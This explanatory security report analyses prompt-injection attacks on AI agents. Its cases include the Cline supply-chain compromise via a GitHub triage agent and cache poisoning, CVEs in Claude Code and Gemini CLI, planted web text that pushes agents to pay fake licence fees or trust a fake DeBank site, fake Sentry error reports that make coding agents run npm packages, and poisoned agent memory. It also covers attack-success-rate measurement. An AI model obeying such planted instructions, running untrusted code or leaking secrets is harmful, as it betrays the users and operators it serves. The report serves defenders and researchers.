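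Anyone can read what a triage agent writes in a public issue, so permission to edit issues is mostly harmless only if the agent has no access to secrets. The program that runs the agent needs the Gemini key to call the model, but a command that edits an issue doesn't. The workflow could in principle have kept the key from the commands the model writes, as Copilot's filter tried to do.

Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman told CyberScoop that it was "not an isolated case", and Aikido reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies have the same pattern.

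By default, the general GitHub components for Claude Code and Codex run only if the person who triggered the workflow has write access to the project, a protection that Google's triage workflow lacked. A maintainer can remove this limit for Claude Code by setting allowed_non_write_users to "*", which stands for everyone. Daelman calls this extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger such a workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, whether the workflow pasted the attacker's text into the prompt or Claude fetched it itself.

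The corresponding setting for Codex is allow-users. A second setting, safety-strategy, removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner by default. Daelman considers a Codex workflow vulnerable only if the maintainer has weakened both settings. He also warns about AI Inference, GitHub's simpler component for sending a prompt to a model. Its enable-github-mcp option connects the model to GitHub's own tools, and an attacker whose injection succeeds can then use them with a privileged token.

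These settings are appealing because strangers report many of a public project's bugs, and a triage agent that responds only to the maintainers' own issues is of little use.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers have announced five million installations. In December 2025, they added a workflow in which Claude answered and sorted new issues. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) found that the workflow was set to let anyone trigger it, gave Claude a shell and tools for editing files and reading the web, and put each issue's title directly in the prompt.

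Khan tested the weakness on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own API key. He wrote an issue title that imitated an error message and told Claude Opus 4.5 to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to point to Cline's own repository but led to code in a fork, which an attacker could control. Installing a package can automatically start a script inside it, so Claude had no chance to read the script first. Claude complied in every attempt, although Khan does not say how many he made. As in Friendly Fire, the command looked routine but started a dangerous program.

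An attacker who got this far would have found little to steal. Cline had restricted the job's GitHub token, and the only other secret was an Anthropic API key. The tokens for publishing Cline belonged to the separate workflows that built a test version every night.

But the triage job and the nightly jobs shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files that workflows use repeatedly, such as downloaded packages. Any workflow that runs on a project's main branch can write to this cache, even if its steps never use it. Workflows cannot overwrite an existing entry, but when the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real packages, then store altered ones under the same names. The nightly job would load these, run the attacker's code and expose its publishing tokens. In November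 2025, GitHub had begun to delete the excess immediately instead of once a day, which in Khan's view made the technique much easier.

The nightly tokens could also publish the regular version of Cline. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, which distribute its editor extension, issue tokens to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for both versions. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline released both versions of its command-line tool under the same package name.

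Shared caches are a security risk even without AI. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a job in the web framework Angular that put a contributor's branch name into a shell command. The job had a read-only token and used no secrets, so the mistake looked harmless until Khan considered the cache. Limiting an agent's token is therefore not enough if the agent can change files that a more privileged job will use.

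Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the AI workflows that day, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs and replaced its credentials. The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have Cline tokens that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

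On 17 February, an intruder published version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool on npm with one added script. The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the machine of anyone who installed or updated the tool. After the release, Cline admitted to Khan that it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The release was live for about eight hours, according to the official advisory cited in SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

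LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time, though some were probably automated. The editor extension was not affected. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News that he considered the overall impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. However, whoever held the token could have added malware just as easily.

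The published accounts disagree about how firmly this release can be linked to the triage agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Gooding is more careful, calling the cache poisoning only suspected in the title of *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* claims that a bug hunter found Khan's test before Khan published his findings and used it against Cline. Khan had to deny responsibility, and he says in a statement carried by the AI Incident Database that he tested only on his copy and not on Cline's repository.

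Khan's own evidence comes from Cline's public job records. Several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February failed in an unusual way typical of Cacheract, a tool he had written and released to demonstrate attacks on caches. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but does not claim to know that the intruder used it. His suspicion is reasonable because the intruder had to run code in one of the project's workflows to alter the cache, and the triage workflow let anyone do that. According to Plushcap's summary, Cline's post-mortem also traces the vulnerability to the triage workflow.

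| Step | Evidence | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title could make the agent run a stranger's code | Khan's tests on a copy of the repository | Demonstrated on the copy |
| Someone altered the cache that the nightly jobs used | Unusual failures in Cline's job records | Likely |
| The intruder entered through the triage agent | Open to anyone at the time, with no other route known | Likely, but no direct proof |
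| An outsider used a valid npm token that Cline had failed to revoke | Cline's message to Khan | Confirmed by Cline |
| Version 2.3.0 installed OpenClaw and changed nothing else | Cline's comparison with the previous version | Confirmed by Cline |

In this case, a prompt injection therefore probably led to a real compromise of published software, but the language model's part in it is the least well documented. The later steps also depended on ordinary mistakes. Even after the break-in, Cline could have prevented the release by revoking the right token.

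Plate recommends trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release because it comes from the project's own pipeline, and advises maintainers to disable publishing with ordinary tokens. These steps would have made the leftover token useless. They would help less against an intruder who can still run code inside the publishing job, since a release from there would come from the right pipeline.

### Flaws disclosed in summer 2026

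By the summer, researchers were also finding flaws in the restrictions meant to contain a hijacked agent. Elad Meged of Novee Security published several in late July and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August. The flaws affected Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow. According to SC Media, one of the Claude Code flaws let hidden instructions in an issue run code on the runner, which could expose API tokens and allow changes to the repository.

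Meged sees a common cause: the product marks something as safe at one stage, and a later component relies on that mark for an action that needs more authority (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). Two of the flaws with CVE numbers show how this works.

CVE-2026-54316 is a vulnerability in Claude Code's web-fetching tool. The tool could visit a list of sites without asking the user, and the list included all of huggingface.co, where people share AI models and anyone can create a repository. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which carries Anthropic's advisory, explains that requests to an attacker's repository went through without a permission prompt and that the operator's own limits on tools did not apply to them.

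An agent can leak a secret just by downloading files. Hugging Face counts the downloads of each file, so an attacker could plant instructions that made Claude request particular files in the attacker's repository, then check the counts to see which ones it had requested. If Claude chose the files according to the contents of a secret, the attacker could work out the secret without Claude sending it as text. This method is slow, but it can work for something as short as an API key.

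OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.0, and lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163, in which Anthropic fixed it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record, showed no known exploitation on 23 June. The attacker first had to get planted text into Claude's context, which partly explains the medium score. Operators who control egress with a list of allowed addresses assume that the owner of each address controls what happens there. This assumption fails on a site where strangers can publish files. Copilot's firewall had the same weakness with GitHub.

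CVE-2026-12537 is a flaw in Gemini CLI and in the GitHub component built on it. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, as it does in a pipeline, it automatically trusted its working folder. It loaded settings and environment variables from that folder, according to the advisory in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*. In a workflow that reviews pull requests, the folder can contain files a stranger has just submitted.

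The most serious consequence was in the code that starts the sandbox. Gemini CLI can run inside a container, and its launcher builds an operating-system command to start it. According to *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the launcher did not neutralise dangerous input, so a malicious settings file in the folder could add its own commands. These ran directly on the runner before the container existed, so the sandbox could not stop them. The attack as described does not require the model to read or obey planted text, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it.

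The flaw scores 10.0, the maximum, under the newest version of CVSS but 7.8 under the previous one. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) dates Google's advisory to 24 April, but MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) dates the CVE record to 24 June. In the two months between, companies that search for vulnerable software by CVE number could have missed the flaw.

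The same update fixed a flaw in how Gemini CLI applied lists of allowed tools in its yolo mode, in which it acts without asking for approval. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* gives Google's explanation that this mode ignored detailed restrictions on shell commands, so a maintainer who meant to allow only the command for printing text had allowed every command. Daelman's attack on the triage agent did not need this flaw, because the editing command was on the list. In other workflows, though, maintainers may have relied on a restriction that had no effect.

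In a pipeline, Gemini CLI now loads settings from a folder only if maintainers have marked that folder as trusted. Workflows that relied on the old behaviour will not load those settings until someone updates the workflow. The quickest fix is to mark the folder as trusted, but in a workflow that reviews strangers' pull requests, this would again let the sender of a pull request supply the agent's settings.

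## Agents that read web pages, email and error reports

To reach an agent in a build pipeline, an attacker has to find a project that uses one and write on its GitHub page. Other agents read sources that almost anyone can write to. A research agent searches the web, an assistant sorts its user's email, and a coding agent looks up errors that a website's visitors have encountered.

Security companies have found many web pages with text planted for AI agents to read. Planted text shows only that somebody tried something, perhaps as a joke. If an agent obeys the text in a test, the attack can work against that model with those tools. The two main studies of the open web found plenty of planted text, and one ran such a test, but neither confirmed a victim, meaning someone who lost money, data or control of a machine because their agent obeyed planted text during real work.

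### Text planted on public pages

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases and sorts them by how much harm the text could do if an agent followed it.

| Severity | Purpose of the text | What its author wanted from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Waste the agent's effort or spoil its answer | An irrelevant reply; one word repeated five million times |
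| Medium | Bias a judgement | A high rating for a job candidate; a spa review without criticism |
| High | Make money or promote a scam | A recommendation for a fake betting site; a paid subscription; a donation; a purchase of running shoes; a transfer of $5,000 |
| Critical | Destroy data, crash a machine or reveal confidential information | A deleted database; a wiped and overloaded computer; a company's contact details |

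Producing irrelevant output was the most common aim in the team's wider data, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data at 14.2% and getting past AI content moderation at 9.5%.

The severity scale doesn't account for the chance of success. One of the texts rated critical is an instruction to delete a database, hidden on a small website. It could work only if an agent with permission to delete a database read that page and obeyed. Another includes an objection to data scraping, so its author may have been protesting, much like the maintainer of jqwik.

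Unit 42 describes its source only as "telemetry", which usually means data that a company's security products send back, and does not say how many pages it examined. Its percentages are shares of the planted texts it caught, so they don't measure how common such texts are on the web. Google had a better basis for estimating that because, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, its researchers used a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month, including blogs, forums and comment sections. They left out social media, where strangers write nearly everything.

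Unit 42 counts 22 techniques, ten for placing the attacker's text on a page and twelve for wording or encoding it. Five of the placement techniques hide the text from people but leave it in the page's code, and two put it in parts of the code that browsers don't display. In the other three, the attacker has a script add the text after the page loads, attaches it to a web address or leaves it in plain view. Nine of the wording techniques change, split or encode the characters to get past filters that look for known phrases. The other three are repeating the request in several languages, imitating a data format, and using social engineering to make the request seem urgent, official or routine.

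Most of the people who planted the instructions Unit 42 found seem to have made little effort. Visible text was the most common placement, at 37.8%, and social engineering made up 85.2% of the wording techniques. A filter that looks only for hidden text would therefore miss more than a third of what Unit 42 found. A filter that removed every instruction addressed to AI would also remove useful ones, such as the notice at the top of Unit 42's article that asks AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

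The most elaborate case, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained text meant to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the ad. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on one page and notes that the attackers had labelled their methods in the code. This suggests that they were working through a list of known tricks without knowing which would work. Unit 42 believes its report was the first of such an attack on an ad checker, but it knows of no confirmed success against a checker in actual use.

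In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint reported ten planted texts that its researchers had verified on live sites, according to OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The attackers' aims included financial fraud and the theft of API keys. Several sites shared the same templates, so there may be fewer attackers than pages.

### Fake documentation that charges for a licence

Zscaler, another security company, also tested whether agents would obey the text it found. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, Paganini (2026) called both active in early July.

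One campaign used a website that looked like the documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The attacker filled the page with search terms about installing packages and fixing errors to raise its search ranking. The attacker claimed in hidden text that a certain error meant a missing licence key, which the developer could buy for $3, and repeated the claim in the structured data that websites provide for search engines. Zscaler thinks some agents may give such data more weight than ordinary text.

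The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and it generated a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment. An agent that paid this way would have received a key, as expected, and could have continued its task. The site also showed the payment options to human visitors, so it could have deceived a developer who wasn't using an agent.

For the test, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments. It ran in a sandbox, with no real money and no spending limit. Zscaler instructed it to help developers and to decide for itself which tools to use. Zscaler tried 26 models, and four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Llama models date from 2024. Zscaler doesn't report how often it ran each model, so one that refused might have paid on another attempt.

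The missing spending limit probably made little difference. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media he suspects the attackers kept the amounts between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the limits people typically set for agents. A cap on each payment would not stop a $3 charge. Requiring the user to approve the first payment to any new recipient would block the charge until the user approved it, which they might do if the explanation looked reasonable.

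Zscaler overstates the result of a sandbox test by calling it "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier attacks. The payments are not evidence that any agent or person had paid for the fake key.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar website. The repositories are named as tools for tasks people might give an agent, such as booking restaurants, applying for visas and watching for new sneaker releases. One of the linked sites is the running-shoe page from Unit 42's survey, so the two companies had found parts of the same operation. Adding up the cases in different reports would therefore count some attackers twice.

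### A false site for a cryptocurrency tracker

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service that shows people their cryptocurrency holdings. The attacker registered the same name with a different domain ending and hid text on the page describing it as the official site and the best answer to searches about DeBank. If an agent gives a user the false address, the user may go there and enter their details, so the attack can work even when the agent has no payment tool.

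Zscaler again tested 26 models, this time asking them which sites were trustworthy. No model accepted the fake site when the official site was also in its context. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was the only source.

The results depend heavily on what the model can compare the page with. For banks and other important services, an operator can reduce the risk by giving the agent the correct address in advance. This does not help with services the operator has never used, which are the ones people are most likely to ask about.

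### Why searching and following links add attackers

An operator who gives an agent a single page to summarise can check who wrote it. When the agent searches the web, the search engine chooses the pages, and anyone who can get a page into the results can put text in the agent's context. Each page's author also influences what the agent reads next by choosing the links. An innocent-looking page may link to one that contains planted text, and strangers may plant text in the comments under an honest author's page.

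The operator sets the agent's permissions before the agent reads any untrusted content. If the agent can read private files during the task, it can still read them after it opens a web page written by a stranger.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the pages an agent might open contains planted text, and that the agent opens 40 pages in a task. If each page carries the same independent risk, the chance that the agent reads at least one planted text is

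1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. Over 100 such tasks, the agent opens 4,000 pages and the chance rises to about 98%. The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, not a measurement. But even if planted text is rare, a company that uses research agents every day should expect them to read some.

Attackers can also improve these odds by inventing a library and writing about it. Hardly any other pages will compete with theirs in a search for its name, unlike in a search for a popular library. The attacker in Zscaler's first campaign had also published a GitHub repository under the invented name. An agent that came across the repository and searched for the library's documentation would probably have found the attacker's site near the top of the results.

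### Fake error reports that reached coding agents

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an outsider can write a company's error reports. Tenet, which sells protection for AI agents, calls the attack "Agentjacking". Error reports seem safer than the open web because they arrive through a monitoring service that the company chose.

Sentry collects error reports when a program fails. Many failures happen in the browsers of a website's visitors, so sites that use Sentry include a key in their code that lets browsers send reports to the site owner's Sentry account. The key does not let anyone read data, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. But anyone can copy it from the site and use it to send a fake report.

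Tenet wrote a fake error report with text that looked like Sentry's own advice on how to resolve the error, including a command to run. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the reports through a connector that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. The agent mistakes the fake advice for Sentry's and runs the command in its shell. The command downloads a package from npm and starts it with the developer's permissions. Sentry only stores and delivers the text, so the attack depends on an agent that can also run commands.

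Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys would have let an attacker send in such a report. Many of them may not have an agent that reads the reports, so fewer may have been vulnerable to the attack. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, 71 of the organisations had sites in a ranking of the million most popular websites.

Tenet had its package send a message to Tenet's server to show whether agents had obeyed. HEAL Security reports that the package looked for secrets in environment variables, checked the sizes of files that hold cloud credentials and marked its messages as a security scan. Such a message is good evidence that the code ran on someone's machine, but to attribute it to a hijacked agent, Tenet also had to rule out other programs that run new npm packages, such as automated scanners.

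Accounts differ on what Tenet counted. Tenet's own post refers to more than 100 agents, Hackread's *Agentjacking* to agents at more than 100 organisations, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* to more than 100 "real-world targets". Hackread says that one of the organisations was a technology company worth about $250 billion, and that the test ended on 17 June, eight days after Tenet published its findings.

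The reported success rate of 85%, across agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, is harder to interpret because none of these accounts includes the number of attempts. It cannot be the share of exposed organisations whose agents ran the command, since 100 out of 2,388 is about 4%. It may be the share of attempts in which an agent read the fake report and then ran the command. It would then measure how persuasive the text was, not how likely a given company is to be successfully attacked.

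These cases are stronger evidence than Zscaler's sandbox test because an outside security firm's code ran on the machines of real companies. The firm says it collected only limited information, so the companies are not confirmed victims of a crime. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says it is unclear whether criminals have used the method.

Tenet also told the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. Barak Sternberg, who led the research, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent investigating a real-looking problem regards the fix as the result of its own reasoning, so a warning about outside data doesn't seem to apply. Tenet didn't measure this, but his interpretation fits the failure of the data label in the CAI experiment.

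Tenet overstates its case when it calls the attack "invisible to every security control." Firewalls and antivirus programs may detect nothing unusual, because developers routinely run commands and download packages. But a person who must approve each command can refuse this one, and egress control can stop the package from sending anything to an unknown server. CPO Magazine reports that sandboxing did not prevent agents from acting on the text, but a sandbox isn't meant to do that. Its value depends on which secrets and addresses the downloaded package can reach from inside it.

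### Who should fix it

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry added a filter for one specific piece of text and declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible". An attacker can get around that filter by changing the text.

Sentry has a point, because it can't require a password from the anonymous visitors whose browsers send genuine reports. It could do more to mark which parts of a report come from outside, but such labels have a poor record. Sternberg accepts that the problem is hard but doesn't think this excuses anyone. He told TechSpective that Sentry can't see what a customer's agent does with a report, and that a company such as Anthropic doesn't know enough about each customer's business to tell a normal package installation from a malicious one. Only the customer knows both, so in practice much of the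 work falls to the customer. Sternberg advises companies to list where their agents operate and what data they read, and to start with the tools that bring in public data.

Other monitoring services have the same weakness. TechSpective reports that Cloudflare and Datadog also let websites send in reports with a public key. Tenet extended its research to such services under the name "Ghostjacking". Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* cites Tenet's figures that 42% of Fortune 500 companies run Cloudflare and 48% run Datadog. These figures do not measure how many companies connect the products to an agent that can run commands.

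### Email and warnings that come too late

An attacker can reach an agent even more directly by email, because this only requires an address. The agent doesn't have to search for anything, and the message may arrive while its user is asleep. The Next Web mentions a test in which a phishing message led an email agent to leak keys for Amazon's cloud service.

Salt Labs, the research team at Salt Security, tested Manus, a general-purpose AI agent. In the test, which became public in October 2026, an email led Manus to run code. Manus detected a problem and displayed a warning only after the code had run.

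Those few seconds are enough for the program to read a password file and send it away. In the CAI experiment, the hostile server completed the whole attack in less than 20 seconds. A late warning can still prompt the user to replace the stolen passwords, but it does not protect the data. To prevent the harm, the harness has to hold back the command until a check has finished, which slows the agent. Running the check alongside the task avoids the delay, and is reasonable for actions the user can undo, such as moving an email to another folder, but not for running code or sending data out.

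The same applies to a person who supervises an agent by reading its log. By the time a suspicious line appears there, the agent has usually already done what the line describes.

### Saved memory and later sessions

Planted text can also take effect long after the attacker plants it. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* points out that text in a database does nothing until an agent reads it and turns it into actions. In its demonstration, the attack encrypted every email address in a customer table with the attacker's key. A fake error report can likewise remain in Sentry until a developer asks an agent to look at it, perhaps weeks after the attacker sent it.

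In both cases the text stays where the attacker put it, and an operator who finds it can delete it. Attacks that reach an agent's memory are harder to remove. At the end of a session, many agents save notes, such as the user's preferences or facts about a project, and the harness adds these notes to the context of later sessions. If planted text influences what the agent saves, the attack continues after the agent has closed the page.

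Suppose the agent in the composting example has no tool for sending files when it reads the page, so the request to send notes.txt fails. However, it saves a note saying that the user likes files backed up to a certain outside address. A week later, the user asks the same agent to organise some tax documents, and this time the agent has internet access. The note is in its context from the start, so it may send the documents to the attacker as a backup.

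The note is also more convincing than the original text because it looks like something the user once said. The web page's text reached the agent as tool output, which models learn to treat with some caution. The agent may have written the note in its own words, so a search for the attacker's text would not find it. The page may also have changed or disappeared by the time anyone looks, leaving the operator with no obvious way to tell where the note came from.

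False facts can persist in the same way. Zscaler warns that an agent that accepts the fake DeBank site could contaminate a store of documents used for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to a model's context. Zscaler did not test this, but its results suggest that such contamination could matter, because all 26 models rejected the fake when they had the official site to compare it with. A saved document that names the fake site as the official one would give the agent a false reference in place of the true one.

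Saved memory therefore weakens the common precaution of reading untrusted content in a session without dangerous tools. The precaution works only if nothing the agent writes in that session reaches a session with those tools without being checked. An operator can turn off memory for sessions in which the agent reads untrusted content, or have the harness record each note's source and ask the user before saving it. After an attack, the operator can use the recorded sources to delete every note from the sessions in which the agent read the attacker's text.

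## How far model training and filters reduce the risk

Many of the attacks described so far worked on models that their developers have since replaced, and newer models resist planted instructions much better. But OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Whether operators can stop isolating their agents and give them a shell, passwords and an open network connection therefore depends on how often the remaining attacks succeed and how persistent the attacker is.

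### Training, filters and action checks

Developers can intervene in the model itself, in the text it reads or in the actions it proposes.

To change the model, they use adversarial training. The developer attacks the model in a simulated environment, collects the planted texts that work and trains the model on tasks that contain them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give a typical reward for this training:

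r = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. Otherwise, each is 0. The agent therefore earns the reward only if it finishes the user's task and not the attacker's. An agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence earns nothing, but some agents learn to stop there anyway, because a single score for a long task doesn't show which step went wrong.

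A filter, such as auto mode's input probe, is a separate classifier that screens incoming text. Some filters only add a warning. Others withhold the text, which is safer, but the agent loses any useful information it contained.

An action check, such as auto mode's classifier, compares each proposed tool call with the user's request. It can stop a harmful action even if nobody noticed the planted text, but it may approve one that looks like part of the job, as in Friendly Fire.

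### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The same results can produce very different rates, depending on whether testers count attempts or environments. If a tester makes 100 attempts in each of ten environments and one attempt succeeds in each, the success rate is 1% per attempt but 100% per environment. Anthropic counted per attempt when it gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment to hijack its browser agent. The per-environment rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying, since the per-attempt rate describes an attacker who has one chance.

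A fixed test set usually makes a defence look more effective than it is. The attacks in it are older than the defence, and the developer may have trained the model on similar ones. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 14 of 37 attack papers use automated search to find effective attack texts, but most tests of defences still use ready-made templates. CAI's added guardrails had also been tested only against attacks that their developers already knew.

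Adaptive testing avoids this because the attacker keeps revising the planted text against the finished defence until an attack works or the budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues based their October 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, on this principle.

He and colleagues use a genetic search of this kind. One language model writes several candidate texts, and the agent works through a task with each. A second model scores how close the agent came to obeying. The first model then rewrites the candidates, drawing on a varied collection of earlier ones to keep the search from settling too soon on a single idea. The attacker gets up to 248 attempts per task.

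The US standards agency NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested agents for hijacking, also says that evaluations need to be adaptive.

### What developers report

The most useful recent comparison comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report of its safety tests. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

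| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, other tools and graphical interfaces. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the test with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It replaced an earlier benchmark that Claude models had nearly saturated.

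The outside partners make the ranking more credible, though Anthropic published it and its own models lead. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so 15 attempts represent an attacker who tries several known texts rather than one who learns from each failure. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has since narrowed the gap.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test included. The comparison leaves out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. The company also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances, so the improvement may be uneven. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5,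 a cheaper model intended for quick, repetitive work, has improved too.

How often attacks succeed can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that when an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan targeted Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, about 14 times the model's 0.5% rate on the fixed collection. The two tests differ in more than the attacker, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the 7.03% to 2.09%.

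The best result so far is for Opus 5 in a web browser. The Space Lab reports an attack success rate of 3.7% without safeguards, and no successful attacks in 129 scenarios with auto mode's input probe and action classifier on. This is not enough to show that prompt injection in browsers has been solved, as The Decoder's headline suggests it may have been. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The scenarios were also Anthropic's own, and real attackers can study the safeguards before choosing a site and the text of an attack.

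### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.5% and 200 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. An attacker who fails 199 times in 200 would therefore probably succeed within 200 attempts.

Published figures show that real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. From that rate, the formula, which assumes independence, predicts 38% success within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, the formula predicts about 3% within 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%.

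The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time in 10 of 100 scenarios and never in the other 90. The average is again 0.5% per attempt. After 200 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded at least once in each of the 10 vulnerable scenarios but in none of the others, so the overall success rate is about 10% instead of 63%.

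This does little to reassure an operator whose agent works in one of the 10. An attacker who can choose a target will also look for those cases, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts can raise the chance of success each time. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the deployment. Someone who emails one person's assistant may get a few attempts before the user notices. The owner of a hostile server can change the planted text for every scan, and someone who publishes a malicious package can first test it privately against a copy of the scanner. Attempts also add up across victims. If 10,000 hostile texts reach agents and each has a 0.2% chance of hijacking its agent, the attackers can expect about 20 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent.

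### Independent adaptive tests

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) tested automated attacks in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, banking, travel booking and team chat. Each of the 80 test cases paired an ordinary user task with an attacker's task. AgentDojo checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, such as sending an email or moving money, so an agent that only says it will obey doesn't count as hijacked.

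The best attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time against GPT-5. However, the researchers ran four searches for attack text and tested each result six times, and in 30% of the task pairs, at least one of the four searches produced a successful attack. The attack text was designed to work across many tasks, which suits an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask for.

The result also depended on the model that wrote the attacks. The success rate of these general attacks on GPT-5 was 0.4% when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 itself did. A low rate may therefore mean only that the tester used a weak model to write the attacks, and the models available to real attackers also improve.

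Some of the findings favour the defender. Crude appeals to authority often worked on a small open model but mostly failed against GPT-5. The general attacks never succeeded on GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which the researchers had kept out of the attacker's training set. The researchers also optimised attack texts on small open models with a different method, which adds strings of odd characters. Those texts succeeded less than 1% of the time. An attacker therefore seems to need access to the target model or a similar one, but anyone can buy access to most commercial models.

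A study by He and colleagues examined how to train a model against such attackers. The researchers first compared two automated tools for finding attacks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith found attacks that worked on 68.75% of 560 training tasks, and RL-Hammer did so on 33.39%. The researchers then trained copies of the model on each tool's successful attacks. At worst, new attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of test cases and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%. In three of four such comparisons, the tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence.

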